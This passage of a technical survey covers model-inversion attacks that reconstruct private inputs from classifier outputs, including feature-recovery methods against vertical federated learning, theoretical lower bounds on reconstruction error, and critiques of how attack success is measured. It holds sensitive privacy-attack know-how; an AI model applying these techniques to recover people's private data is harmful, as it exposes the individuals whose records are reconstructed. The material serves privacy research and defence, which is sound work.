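The mean squared error was zero whenever the number of unknown features did not exceed the limit in the last column. On the drive-diagnosis data, for instance, the attacker recovered ten features of every record, about a fifth of the total.

Above the limit, infinitely many inputs fit the scores. The attack then uses the pseudo-inverse, a standard matrix operation, to calculate the one closest to zero directly. On the credit-card and drive-diagnosis data, this was still far more accurate than random guessing. Drive diagnosis gave better results than news popularity, as expected with ten equations instead of four.

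The credit-card result is less impressive than it looks. To explain why the attack did worse on some datasets, Luo and colleagues derived an upper limit on its error, equal to twice the average squared feature value. The limit was 0.14 for the credit-card data and 0.60 for bank marketing. An attacker who ignored the scores and always guessed zero would have an error of about half the limit, or 0.07 on the credit-card data. Most credit-card features are evidently small, so a method that tends to give small answers does well on them.

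### When the unknowns outnumber the equations

Rassouli and colleagues object to random guessing as a baseline. Random guessing always has a higher expected squared error than answering with the average guess every time, and the difference is the variance of the guesses. For guesses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is one half and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. An attacker who always answers one half therefore has an expected squared error about 0.083 lower than random guessing on every dataset, without seeing any scores.

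When Rassouli and colleagues ran this comparison on four datasets of their own, guessing one half for every feature value mostly beat the equation-solving attack on three of them. It also mostly beat a later attack from *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022), which searches for feature values whose scores match the observed ones. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, say the later attack's errors are two to three times lower than those of earlier attacks. Rassouli and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over equation solving to its searching only between 0 and 1, while the pseudo-inverse can return impossible values outside that range.

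Their own attacks combine the equations with the known range. As an invented example, suppose the bank is missing two features, both between 0 and 1, and has only the equation 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.7. The true values are 0.9 and 0.9. The pairs that fit both the equation and the range form a short line segment from (0.85, 1) to (1, 0.7).

| How the attacker answers | Estimate | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
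| Always one half | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.160 |
| The solution closest to zero | (1.08, 0.54) | 0.081 |
| The solution closest to one half | (0.98, 0.74) | 0.016 |
| The middle of the possible solutions | (0.925, 0.85) | 0.002 |

The last row uses the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every possible solution. It minimizes the largest possible error, a sensible aim for an attacker who knows nothing about how the features are distributed. But if the true values had been (1, 0.7), the solution closest to one half would have been more accurate.

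Finding the exact centre takes too long when there are many features, so Rassouli and colleagues use two approximations. One is the possible solution closest to the point where every feature equals one half. They proved that, for any data, its average squared error is no higher than that of guessing one half for every feature. Neither the pseudo-inverse nor the search by Jiang and colleagues has such a guarantee.

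### Knowing only the signs of the parameters

Collecting more predictions doesn't help with any of these calculations, because a hundred applicants give the bank a hundred times as many equations but also a hundred times as many unknowns. More predictions do help if the bank doesn't know the parameters of the company's part of the model, since those are the same for every applicant.

Rassouli and colleagues study this case for a company with a single feature x between 0 and 1. The bank knows its own weights but not the company's weight ω or the model's constant b. After subtracting its own part, it is left with one number per applicant,

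v = ωx + b.

Suppose the bank knows that ω and b are both positive. The applicant with the largest v must have the largest x, and among many applicants that x is probably close to 1. The smallest x is probably close to 0. The bank therefore assigns 1 and 0 to those two applicants and places everyone else in proportion:

x̂ = (v − smallest v) / (largest v − smallest v).

With ω = 2 and b = 1, neither of which the bank knows, five applicants might look like this:

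| True feature | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number the bank sees | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Bank's estimate | 0 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |

The remaining error depends on how far the two extreme applicants are from 0 and 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of applicants grows. In a test on one feature of the bank-marketing data, a measure of changes in employment, the attacker knew only that ω and b had the same sign. The average error approached zero as the number of predictions rose from 1 to 100.

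The bank uses the signs of ω and b to tell which end of the scale is which. If it knows only that the signs are opposite, and it sees both positive and negative numbers, it can't tell whether an applicant's feature is x or 1 − x. Averaging the two possibilities gives one half for every applicant. The method also assumes that some applicants' features are close to each end of the range, and it works only when one feature is unknown.

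### Ruling out branches of a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant is over 30. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which names a class. The tree outputs only a label, so the attacker has no probabilities to turn into equations. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker instead rules out every path that contradicts the features it knows, then every path that ends in a class other than the one the tree returned.

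In one example, a decision tree has five paths. The bank knows that the applicant is 25 and earns 2,000, which rules out three of them. The other two differ in whether the deposit is above 5,000, and they end in different classes. When the tree returns class 1, the bank learns that the deposit is above 5,000, but not the exact amount, because any deposit above 5,000 would lead to the same leaf. If several paths remain after the class is known, the attacker picks one at random.

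Because this attack returns ranges, the researchers scored it by the share of unknown features it placed on the correct side of the tree's tests. It did better than choosing a path at random, and it generally became less accurate as more features were unknown. On the drive-diagnosis data, though, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. That dataset has 11 classes, so only a few paths lead to each class, and the label alone rules out most of the tree. A tree may also leave some features untested, and it gives no information about those.

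The attack shows that a label alone can reveal a specific fact about a person if the attacker already knows much of the input. If the attacker had not known the applicant's age and income, three paths would have been consistent with class 1 instead of one.

### Pooling many predictions

Neither equation solving nor elimination works well on larger models. A neural network has layers of nonlinear steps between the features and the logits, so the equations are no longer linear. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. If 40 of 100 trees vote for a class, about 10²⁸ different sets of trees could have cast those votes.

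For these models, Luo and colleagues trained a second neural network, a generator, on predictions that the bank had saved over a week or a month. The generator takes the bank's features for one applicant and some random numbers, and produces a guess at the company's features. The bank runs the classifier on its own features combined with the guess, and compares the resulting scores with those the applicant received. It then adjusts the generator to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this over all the saved predictions. The bank never needs a true example of the company's data.

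The adjustment step requires a classifier whose output changes smoothly with its input. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so the attacker first trains a neural network to imitate the forest and uses the imitation instead.

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time, using logistic regression on the bank-marketing data with 40% of the features unknown.

| Version of the attack | Mean squared error |
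| --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.1216 |
| Without the penalty on widely scattered guesses | 0.1474 |
| Without the random numbers | 0.1514 |
| Without the bank's own features | 0.1705 |
| Without the generator, fitting guesses to the scores directly | 0.2862 |
| Random guessing | 0.2459 |

The complete attack halves the error of random guessing. But Rassouli and colleagues' argument implies that always guessing 0.5 would give an error between about 0.16 and 0.18, depending on which of two kinds of random guess the table reports. The attack reduces that error by only a quarter to a third. Without the bank's own features, it does about as well as always guessing 0.5.

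The attack therefore relies mostly on correlations between what the bank knows and what it wants to know. Its errors were largest for features that correlated weakly with the bank's data and with the scores, so a bank that knows an applicant's income should trust its estimate of the deposit more than its estimate of the shopping figure. Accuracy rose as the bank saved more predictions and fell as the share of unknown features grew, although even at 60% unknown the attack was much better than random guessing. The attack was more accurate on neural networks than on logistic regression or random forests. On forests with 10% of the features unknown, its estimates fell on the correct side of more than 80% of the tests for two of the datasets.

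The finished generator takes only the bank's own features and random numbers as input. An applicant's scores affect the estimate only because the generator's training data included them. *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Varasteh, 2023) describes an attack that doesn't need the applicant's score at all. The bank trains a separate model on the data available to it and uses that model in the attack. Scores it has seen for other people make the attack more accurate. The bank infers part of what it learns about an applicant's deposit from their income, so that part doesn't come from the output for that applicant.

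### What changes with a photograph

Most of the assumptions behind the exact solution don't hold for modern image classifiers. The log-ratios still give the exact differences between logits, but the logits are not weighted sums of the pixels. Some nonlinear functions can be reversed and others can't, depending on limits that apply to every attack.

Even if the classifier were linear, the attacker would have too few equations to calculate the input exactly. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 values, and ten class scores give nine equations. The attacker could calculate nine weighted sums of the pixel values exactly, but the picture could still change in 3,063 independent directions without affecting the scores. A standard ImageNet classifier gives 999 equations for about 150,000 values. A truncated output gives even fewer equations, because five released scores provide only four log-ratios.

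The bank succeeds because it already knows most of the input. Similarly, an attacker who had a linear CIFAR-10 classifier's parameters, its scores for a photograph, and all but three of the photograph's pixels could usually calculate the missing three. Each pixel has three colour values, so there are nine unknowns and nine equations. Someone who sees only the scores for a stranger's photograph has none of the pixels, and a curious user doesn't have the classifier's parameters either.

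Some researchers apply these attacks to images by dividing each picture between the parties. In *PRIVEE*, Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran the search attack of Jiang and colleagues on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 5 to 25 parties and an attacker who knew the whole model. Without any defence, the mean squared error was around 0.1 in nearly every test. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixels have a variance of about 0.095, which is the error from guessing the same average grey for every pixel. If the researchers used that scale, the attack recovered very little of the digits.

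## What limits every possible reconstruction?

A failed attack is weak evidence that an output is safe, because someone may later find a better attack. Maeng and colleagues note that researchers have broken many encoding schemes that at first seemed private. A limit on every possible attack has to follow from the relation between the input and the output.

### Counting bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label that names one of k classes carries at most log₂ k bits on average, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes and about 10 for a thousand. It carries that much only if the classes are equally common. An age check that 90% of users pass reveals 0.47 bits on average, with 0.15 bits from a pass and 3.3 from the rarer fail.

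Scores have room for much more.

| What a ten-class classifier releases | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- |
| Label | 3.3 bits |
| Ten scores rounded to two decimals | 67 bits |
| Ten scores stored as 32-bit numbers | 320 bits |

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, so no attack could recover every possible image of that size from a 320-bit output. But people submit photographs rather than random pixels, and the attacker may already have a list of candidates. Identifying one photograph out of a million takes only 20 bits, so a short output doesn't guarantee privacy.

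If a classifier's scores had unlimited precision, they could hold the entire input. The single number 0.2781 can encode both 0.27 and 0.81, and a long enough decimal could encode every pixel of a photograph. The earlier count of nine equations for 3,072 unknowns doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the unknowns can take any value, whereas a pixel can take only 256. However, ordinary training doesn't arrange scores this way, and a tiny error in the score would destroy the encoded digits. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) divides the information near a network's output into the identity of the class, which accounts for at most log₂ k bits when there are k classes, and the variation among inputs of the same class.

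The attacker can't add to whatever the output carries. Mutual information, written I(a; b), is the number of bits by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about a, on average. Because the attacker computes x̂ from F(x),

I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; F(x)).

A larger inversion network or a longer search may use the classifier's output better, but by the data-processing inequality, neither can add information about the victim. Any correct detail that doesn't come from the output comes from prior knowledge, so a sharp, lifelike face may contain no more information about the victim than a blurred one.

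### From bits to error

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to turn a number of bits into an unavoidable error. They study training data, but the formula is general. In the simplest case the input consists of d independent values that follow a bell curve with variance v. An attacker who receives R bits then has

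mean squared error ≥ v · 2^(−2R/d).

Each extra bit per input value cuts this minimum to a quarter. If the input is a single number, the 3.3 bits in a ten-class label could reduce the error to as little as 1% of v. The same 3.3 bits spread over 784 independent pixels would leave an error of at least 99.4% of v, and 320 bits would leave at least 57%.

Real images are much more predictable than independent pixels, so an attacker needs fewer bits of information to reconstruct them. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) averaged all the MNIST training images that share a label. The averages for 7, 1 and 0 looked surprisingly like individual handwritten digits, and an attacker needs only the label to produce them. The same method fails on CIFAR-10, where cats vary too much for their average to look like any one cat. An accurate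 digit classifier has to reveal the label, so no defence can prevent this much reconstruction. Hwang and colleagues conclude that researchers who claim otherwise probably tested a weak attack.

The general formula replaces v with the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable they are. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar minimum for activations, based on the entropy that remains in the input once the attacker has seen them. Both approaches need something that restricts the output, such as random noise or a small set of possible values. Xia and colleagues' minimum is zero if a classifier releases exact scores that vary smoothly with a continuous input. Bit counts are therefore most useful for labels and coarsely rounded scores. For precise scores, researchers look at how much the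 output changes when the input changes.

### Sensitivity and noise

The Jacobian of a classifier at an input x is a table J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which score i changes as input value j changes. For example, if brightening pixel j by 0.01 raises score i by 0.03, the entry is 3.

How much a given sensitivity reveals depends on the noise. Suppose the service adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every score before releasing it. Fisher information measures how well the noisy scores distinguish an input from others close to it. For this kind of noise it is the matrix

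I(x) = JᵀJ / σ².

With one input value and one score, the Fisher information is the sensitivity divided by the noise, squared. A sensitivity of 3 and noise of 0.5 give (3 / 0.5)² = 36.

An attacker is unbiased if its guesses are correct on average over the noise. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased attacker in this example has an expected squared error of at least 1/36, or about 0.028. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) bases a measure of leakage on unbiased attackers for simplicity. Most real attackers are biased because they pull their guesses towards what is plausible. In the extreme case, an attacker who always guesses the average face has the same error however much the scores reveal.

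### The 2023 bound

Maeng and colleagues derived a bound that covers biased attackers too. It comes from the van Trees inequality, an older result in statistics:

mean squared error ≥ d / (trace of E[I(x)] + trace of S).

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and E is again the average over inputs. S is the information the attacker has before seeing any output, measured by how sharply the probability density of the data changes from one input to the next. For values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, each value adds 1/τ² to S, so a narrow, predictable distribution gives the attacker more information to start with.

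The bound has two main conditions. First, the output must include random noise and depend smoothly on the input, which requires replacing some common network components, such as ReLU units, with smooth approximations. Second, the data must have a smooth probability density. Natural images don't, so Maeng and colleagues added some noise to every image, and their bound applies to these noisy images.

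In a test on artificial data, an encoder multiplied 784 normally distributed values by a random matrix and released the result with noise. An unbiased attack had an error almost exactly equal to the Cramér–Rao bound. An attack that used the distribution of the inputs had an error below the Cramér–Rao bound, but neither attack had an error below the van Trees bound.

The bound also held on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, one attack had a smaller error than the calculated minimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so the researchers had to estimate S from examples, and they suspect the estimate failed. An estimate of S that is too small understates the attacker's prior knowledge, which makes the calculated minimum too high.

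The bound can also be too low when the output noise is small. Halving σ quadruples the Fisher information, so the bound falls towards zero as the noise does. That is right if the output depends on every part of the input. But the bound also falls to zero when the output does not depend on half of the input, even though the attacker can then only guess that half.

### Two inputs, one of them hidden

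Hwang and colleagues fix this by treating each direction separately. A direction here is any pattern of change to the input, such as brightening one pixel or darkening the whole left side of a picture. Their bound is

mean squared error ≥ (1/d) · trace of (E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹.

The 2023 bound adds up the information over all directions and then inverts the total. The 2026 bound inverts the information in each direction separately, which gives a minimum error for each, and then averages those errors. The two bounds agree when the information is equal in every direction. Otherwise the 2026 bound is higher, because having a lot of information about one direction no longer makes up for having little about another.

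For example, suppose a private input consists of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The output is x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The Fisher information is 99 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and S adds 1 for each. The bounds are

2023: 2 / (99 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.020

2026: ½ · [1/(99 + 1) + 1/(0 + 1)] = 0.505.

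The true minimum is also 0.505. The best estimate of x₁ is 0.99 times the output, which leaves an average squared error of 0.01. The best estimate of x₂ is always 0, which leaves an error of 1, and the average of the two errors is 0.505. The 2023 bound is correct, since no attacker can have an error below 0.020, but it is about 25 times lower than the true minimum.

The gap widens as the noise shrinks. In this example the 2026 bound equals the true minimum in every row.

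| Standard deviation of the noise | Fisher information about x₁ | 2023 bound | 2026 bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.333 | 9 | 0.182 | 0.550 |
| 0.101 | 99 | 0.020 | 0.505 |
| 0.010 | 9,999 | 0.0002 | 0.500 |
| None | Unlimited | 0 | 0.500 |

The last row needs a separate formula, because dividing by σ² is impossible when σ is zero. Hwang and colleagues drop the σ² and average JᵀJ alone over all inputs. Suppose this average shows no response at all in some direction. A squared response is never negative, so an average of zero means that the output doesn't respond in that direction at any input. The attacker's estimate then can't depend on that part of the input either. If the columns of a matrix U are these hidden directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, then

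mean squared error ≥ (1/d) · trace of (UᵀSU)⁻¹.

Here the only hidden direction is x₂, and the formula gives ½ · 1 = 0.5.

Prior knowledge can still reveal much of a hidden direction. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, an attacker who knows x₁ can predict x₂ with an average squared error of 0.19. The noise-free minimum error falls from 0.5 to 0.095, although the output still doesn't respond to x₂. Similarly, the bank in the study by Luo and colleagues could estimate a deposit partly from an applicant's income.

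Hwang and colleagues also extend both versions to perceptual measures such as LPIPS, which compare the features that an image network computes from two pictures. The minimum is high when the hidden directions strongly change those features, and low when only faint background texture is hidden.

### Tests on digits and photographs

The tests of the 2026 bounds used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with smoothing noise of 0.1, and outputs with noise of 0.001 or none. Some encoders were linear, and others were the early layers of neural networks with random or trained weights. The researchers attacked them by searching for a plausible image whose output matched the observed one, and by training an inversion network.

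For bell-curve data and linear encoders, the best possible attack's error exactly matched the bounds. On real images, no attack had a squared error below the bounds, and the bounds were reasonably close to the attacks for most of the linear encoders. They were much looser for trained networks cut at a deeper layer. This may be because the bounds miss some of the difficulty that depth adds or because the attacks were too weak, and the two explanations can't be distinguished with these tests. Each result on real images averages only 16 pictures. The LPIPS bounds also held, but they hardly changed as the output became shorter, so they are little use for comparing short outputs.

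The noise-free results depend on a judgement about which directions count as hidden. An estimated response is rarely exactly zero, so the researchers treated a direction as hidden if its average squared response was less than 0.0001 times the largest. When they raised this threshold to 0.01, some attacks did better than the supposed minimum, and when they lowered it to zero, the bounds were safe but very loose. At 0.0001 the bounds held in every test, but the proof does not cover them, because without noise even a tiny response can reveal a value exactly.

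A reconstruction can still be recognisable when the lower bound on its error is close to the error of guessing without the output. Some MNIST digits were legible when the bound was only 0.5% below that level, because an attacker needs little information to draw a convincing digit.

### From embeddings to class scores

Both papers study embeddings, which are encoded versions of private data, such as the activations in split inference. Their theorems apply to any function that maps an input to a list of numbers and meets certain conditions, so a classifier's logits or confidence vector can take the embedding's place if the function that produces it meets those conditions.

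The bounds that rely on noise apply only if the service adds fresh random noise to the scores, which ordinary classifiers don't do. Noise from private training doesn't meet this condition. If a victim submits the same photograph ten times and each output has its own noise, the attacker has ten times the Fisher information.

The noise-free bound applies to exact scores if the classifier and the data's density are both smooth. Labels and truncated outputs change in jumps, so they have no useful Jacobian. But they are computed from the full scores, so any lower bound on reconstruction error that holds for the scores also holds for them.

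The effect of adding noise to a classifier's probabilities, unlike that of adding it to the logits, depends on how confident the classifier is. With two classes, the probability p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in the difference between the logits. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The same noise on the probability therefore leaves about 60,000 times less Fisher information about the logit difference at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. Without noise, this effect disappears because the probabilities give the logit differences exactly.

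All these bounds are averages over possible inputs, so some victims may be much more exposed than the bound suggests. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) found that training makes a network's internal values most sensitive near the boundaries between classes. If this carries over to noisy scores, a photograph near a boundary would reveal more than one the network classifies with confidence.

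### When the hidden directions change

The noise-free bound has a more serious problem with ordinary neural networks. As with a linear classifier, the confidence vector at any one photograph responds to changes in at most k − 1 independent directions, a limit that *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) derives for neural networks. For CIFAR-10, that again leaves at least 3,063 hidden directions. In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) moved MNIST images along such directions. The images soon became meaningless to people, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

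The minimum error this bound guarantees may be lower than it seems, because the bound counts a direction as hidden only if moving along it leaves the output unchanged at every input. A nonlinear classifier can respond to different directions at different photographs. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, measured this on a ten-class MNIST network with smooth units. At each of 100 random points, the output responded to nine directions. Adding the directions that result from combining small moves along those nine in different orders raised the total to about 45. If the nine were the same everywhere, the total would have stayed at nine.

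The total stayed at nine directions for a network with ReLU units. Such a network is linear within each small region of the input space, so the nine directions change only at the borders between regions.

Averaging over photographs combines all these directions. If each photograph contributes nine, 342 photographs are enough in principle to cover all 3,072. The average then has full rank, meaning no direction is hidden at every input, and the noise-free bound is zero.

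The bound can be zero even when the attacker can't recover the input. Suppose a classifier takes two independent standard normal numbers and releases the score x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin. At any point, the score changes as the input moves away from the origin but not as it moves around it. The direction away from the origin differs from point to point, so the averaged matrix has full rank and the bound is zero. The attacker learns which circle the input lies on, but not where on the circle it is. The average of all the points on a circle is its centre, so the best guess under squared error is (0, 0) for every score. This gives an error of 1, the same as if the attacker had seen no output.

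## How can one tell whether a reconstruction succeeded?

A researcher who tests an attack has both the victim's input and the reconstruction, so the distance between them is easy to measure, but it is harder to interpret. The distance may be small entirely because of what the attacker knew beforehand, and a reconstructed face may be recognisable even when the distance is large.

### Three ways to compare two pictures

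Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared error).

A higher PSNR is better. Adding 10 dB cuts the mean squared error to a tenth, and adding 3 dB cuts it to about half. The mean squared error is 10^(−PSNR/10), so 22.1 dB corresponds to an error of about 0.006 and 15.4 dB to about 0.029.

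An attacker who learned nothing would score well above 0 dB. A score of 0 dB means an error of 1, which happens only if the original is pure black and white and the reconstruction is its exact negative. Guessing the average grey for every pixel scores about 10 dB on MNIST digits and about 12 dB on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the two pictures one small window at a time. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average brightness of a window in the original and in the reconstruction, v₁ and v₂ the variances of its pixels, and v₁₂ their covariance, which is large when the two windows have the same pattern. Then

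SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2v₁₂ + b) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(v₁ + v₂ + b)],

where a and b are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated patterns score close to 0.

Suppose a window is a checkerboard of pixels with values 0.3 and 0.7. One reconstruction makes every pixel 0.2 too bright, and another is a flat grey of 0.5. Both are wrong by 0.2 at every pixel, so both have a PSNR of 14 dB. The SSIM is 0.95 for the bright checkerboard and 0.02 for the flat grey.

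LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance from the earlier sections, runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal values at several layers. The distance is a weighted sum of the squared differences, with weights that come from people's judgements about which pictures look alike.

None of these measures matches human judgement closely. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, reconstructed small photographs from CIFAR-100 using the gradients of 14 classifiers. Five people tried to name the class of each reconstruction. The researchers then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, first using the human answers and then using each measure. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. This means that SSIM put two classifiers in the same order as people did about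 65% of the time and LPIPS about 70%, where chance would give 50%.

The human test also has a weakness, because it counted naming the class correctly as a leak, so a picture of a typical member of the class would pass. For faces, Sun and colleagues asked the better question of whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same person, and they mixed in mismatched pairs to guard against biased answers.

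### Reconstruction risk

Malekzadeh and Gündüz object that distances like squared error treat pixels as unrelated, although neighbouring pixels usually change together. For their experiments on deliberately leaky classifiers they introduced a measure based on the Mahalanobis distance,

d(a, b) = √[(a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If the input values are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each difference by that value's standard deviation before computing the ordinary distance. With μ as the mean of the data, the reconstruction risk is

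R = average of d(x, μ) / d(x, x̂)

over the test inputs. Guessing the mean scores 1 on every dataset, and R grows without limit as the reconstructions approach the originals. The numerator gives unusual inputs more weight. If two reconstructions are equally far from their originals, the one of the rarer input scores higher, because a rare input is easier to trace to a person.

Suppose each input has two independent values with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01, and the victim's input is (1, 0.1). Each value is one standard deviation from the mean, so d(x, μ) is √2, about 1.41.

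| Reconstruction | Squared error removed, compared with guessing the mean | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), the mean | 0% | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 99% | 1.41 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1% | 1.41 |
| (0.9, 0.09) | 99% | 10 |
| (1, −0.1) | 96% | 0.71 |

R gives the same score for recovering only the small value as for recovering only the large one. The reconstruction in the last row has the large value exactly right but scores worse than the mean, because it adds a small detail that is wrong.

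In photographs, broad areas of light and dark vary a lot from one picture to the next, while fine texture varies little. A blurred but recognisable reconstruction can therefore have an R barely above 1. The 15.4 dB result on CIFAR-10 has an R of 1.009. An attacker would get about the same R on a typical input by recovering 55 of its 3,072 independent directions exactly and guessing the mean for the rest. The 22.1 dB result on MNIST has an R of 1.38.

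The fixed baseline makes R easier to compare across datasets. Malekzadeh and Gündüz's reconstructions had a PSNR of about 19 dB on both CIFAR-100 and the celebrity faces of CelebA. SSIM was 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.81 on CelebA, while R was 1.20 and 1.24. For ordinary classifiers, they list an R of 1 with a PSNR of 0 dB and an SSIM of 0. Guessing the mean would easily beat 0 dB, so the zeros look like placeholders rather than the results of an attack.

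R also gives the background as much weight as the eyes and mouth, so its inventors suggest cropping to the face first if only the face matters. Because R averages ratios, a few excellent reconstructions can dominate it. For example, if nine inputs have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 101, R is 11.

### Likenesses that fit everyone in the class

The average handwritten 7 resembles everyone's 7, including the victim's, so resemblance alone doesn't show that an attack recovered the victim's digit. Hwang and colleagues warn that even white, number-like squiggles on a black background get fairly good MSE and LPIPS scores on MNIST without revealing anything. For their error bounds, they therefore recommend using the ratio between the minimum error without the classifier's output and the minimum error with it.

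The same idea works for an attack. The share of the error it removes is

1 − (error of the attack) / (error of guessing the overall mean).

Comparing the attack with a guess of the overall mean still gives it credit for the label. The average squared distance from the overall mean is the sum of two parts, the average squared distance from each input to its class mean and the average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean. Knowing the class is enough to remove the second part. Suppose, for example, that guessing the overall mean has an error of 0.07, guessing the class mean has 0.05, and the attack has 0.04. The attack removes 43% of the error by the first comparison but 20% by the second, and only the 20% goes beyond the label. The right class for this control is the one the classifier returned, even when it is wrong, because that is what the attacker sees.

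In their attack on training data, Balle and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the image closest to the true one among those the attacker already held. Finding it requires the true image, so the baseline has an advantage over any real attacker. They call it conservative because a faithful reconstruction could still have a larger error than the baseline.

### Convincing pictures of the wrong person

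An attack that uses a face generator returns a sharp, lifelike face even when it has recovered little information about the victim. In most studies of attacks on training data, researchers check such faces with a second classifier, trained on the same people as the attacked one. If the second classifier identifies the face as the target, the attack counts as a success.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) checked this test by showing Google's Gemini 2.0 model each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asking whether they all showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini correctly identified 94% of the matches and 96% of the mismatches. One leading attack on a face classifier succeeded 91% of the time by the standard test but 28% by Gemini's answers. The second classifier had accepted 95% of the images that Gemini accepted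 and 90% of those that Gemini rejected, so it barely distinguished between them.

Another attack, which used a generator trained on faces in works of art, scored 72.5% on the standard test and 1.6% on Gemini's. Gemini mistook 4.4% of real strangers for the target, a higher rate than the attack achieved, so the attack may not have recovered anyone.

Ho and colleagues think the search finds patterns that make classifiers name the target but don't look like the target to people. Classifiers trained on the same task tend to respond to the same patterns. To test this, the researchers gave the second classifier the reconstructions that did not look like the target, and it still named the target for 89% of them. When they gave it real photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names, it gave the assigned name for 0.9%.

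This problem is even more direct in test-time attacks. Many of them search for an image whose scores match the victim's, so matching scores show only that the search worked.

Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have run into the same difficulty. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, shuffled each measurement in the scans separately, which destroyed all information about what the volunteers had seen. They then ran a published method that uses an image generator, produced five pictures for each scan, and kept the one closest to the true picture. The results still looked convincing. The published study had selected its pictures the same way, but an attacker can't do this without already having the true picture.

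They also gave the generator the exact features of the true picture, as if the scan had been read perfectly. The generated pictures had the right subject but didn't look like the original. This check is worth running on any attack that uses a generator, because it shows the best result the generator could achieve.

### Shuffled outputs

For test-time inversion, the corresponding control is to give the attack function another person's output and compare the result with the victim's input. If the score hardly changes, the reconstruction depends little on the output.

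Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, explain why a fixed guess is not always an adequate baseline. In their example, each picture in a private collection is either the Mona Lisa or a photograph of a random citizen, with equal probability. An attacker who always answers "the Mona Lisa" is almost certain to name something in the collection. No attack can beat that, including one that recovers a citizen's photograph. Their solution is to compare the same reconstruction with a fresh collection drawn in the same way. The Mona Lisa matches both collections, but the citizen's photograph matches only the real one. For one photograph and a classifier, the condition for safety becomes

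Pr[x̂ matches x] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[x̂ matches x′] + δ,

where x′ is an unrelated person's input and ε and δ are small.

Under squared error, the shuffling test can't replace the comparison with guessing the mean. In the earlier example, the input is 0, 0.4 or 1 and the attacker answers 0.2, 0.2 or 1. The average error is 0.027 with the right output, 0.311 with a shuffled one, and 0.169 for guessing the mean. The shuffled attack does worse than guessing the mean because it gives definite answers based on the wrong person's output. An attack whose error was 0.20 with the right output and 0.30 with a shuffled one would pass the shuffling test, but the attacker would do better to ignore the output and guess the mean.

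Shuffling outputs across classes also doesn't show whether the attack used anything beyond the label. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of efforts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose a control within each category. For a classifier, the equivalent is to exchange outputs only between victims who received the same label. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as a diagnostic that still needs validation.

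### Line-ups

In a line-up test, the true input is mixed with other candidates, and the reconstruction succeeds if the true input is the candidate closest to it. The test's difficulty depends heavily on the other candidates. For example, suppose an attacker always returns the average of the true input's class, and this average is closer to every member of that class than to any other input. The attacker then passes every time the other candidates all come from different classes, but does no better than chance when they all come from the same class as the true input.

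| Line-up | Random choice | Attacker who knows only the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True input and 1 random other | 50% | 95% |
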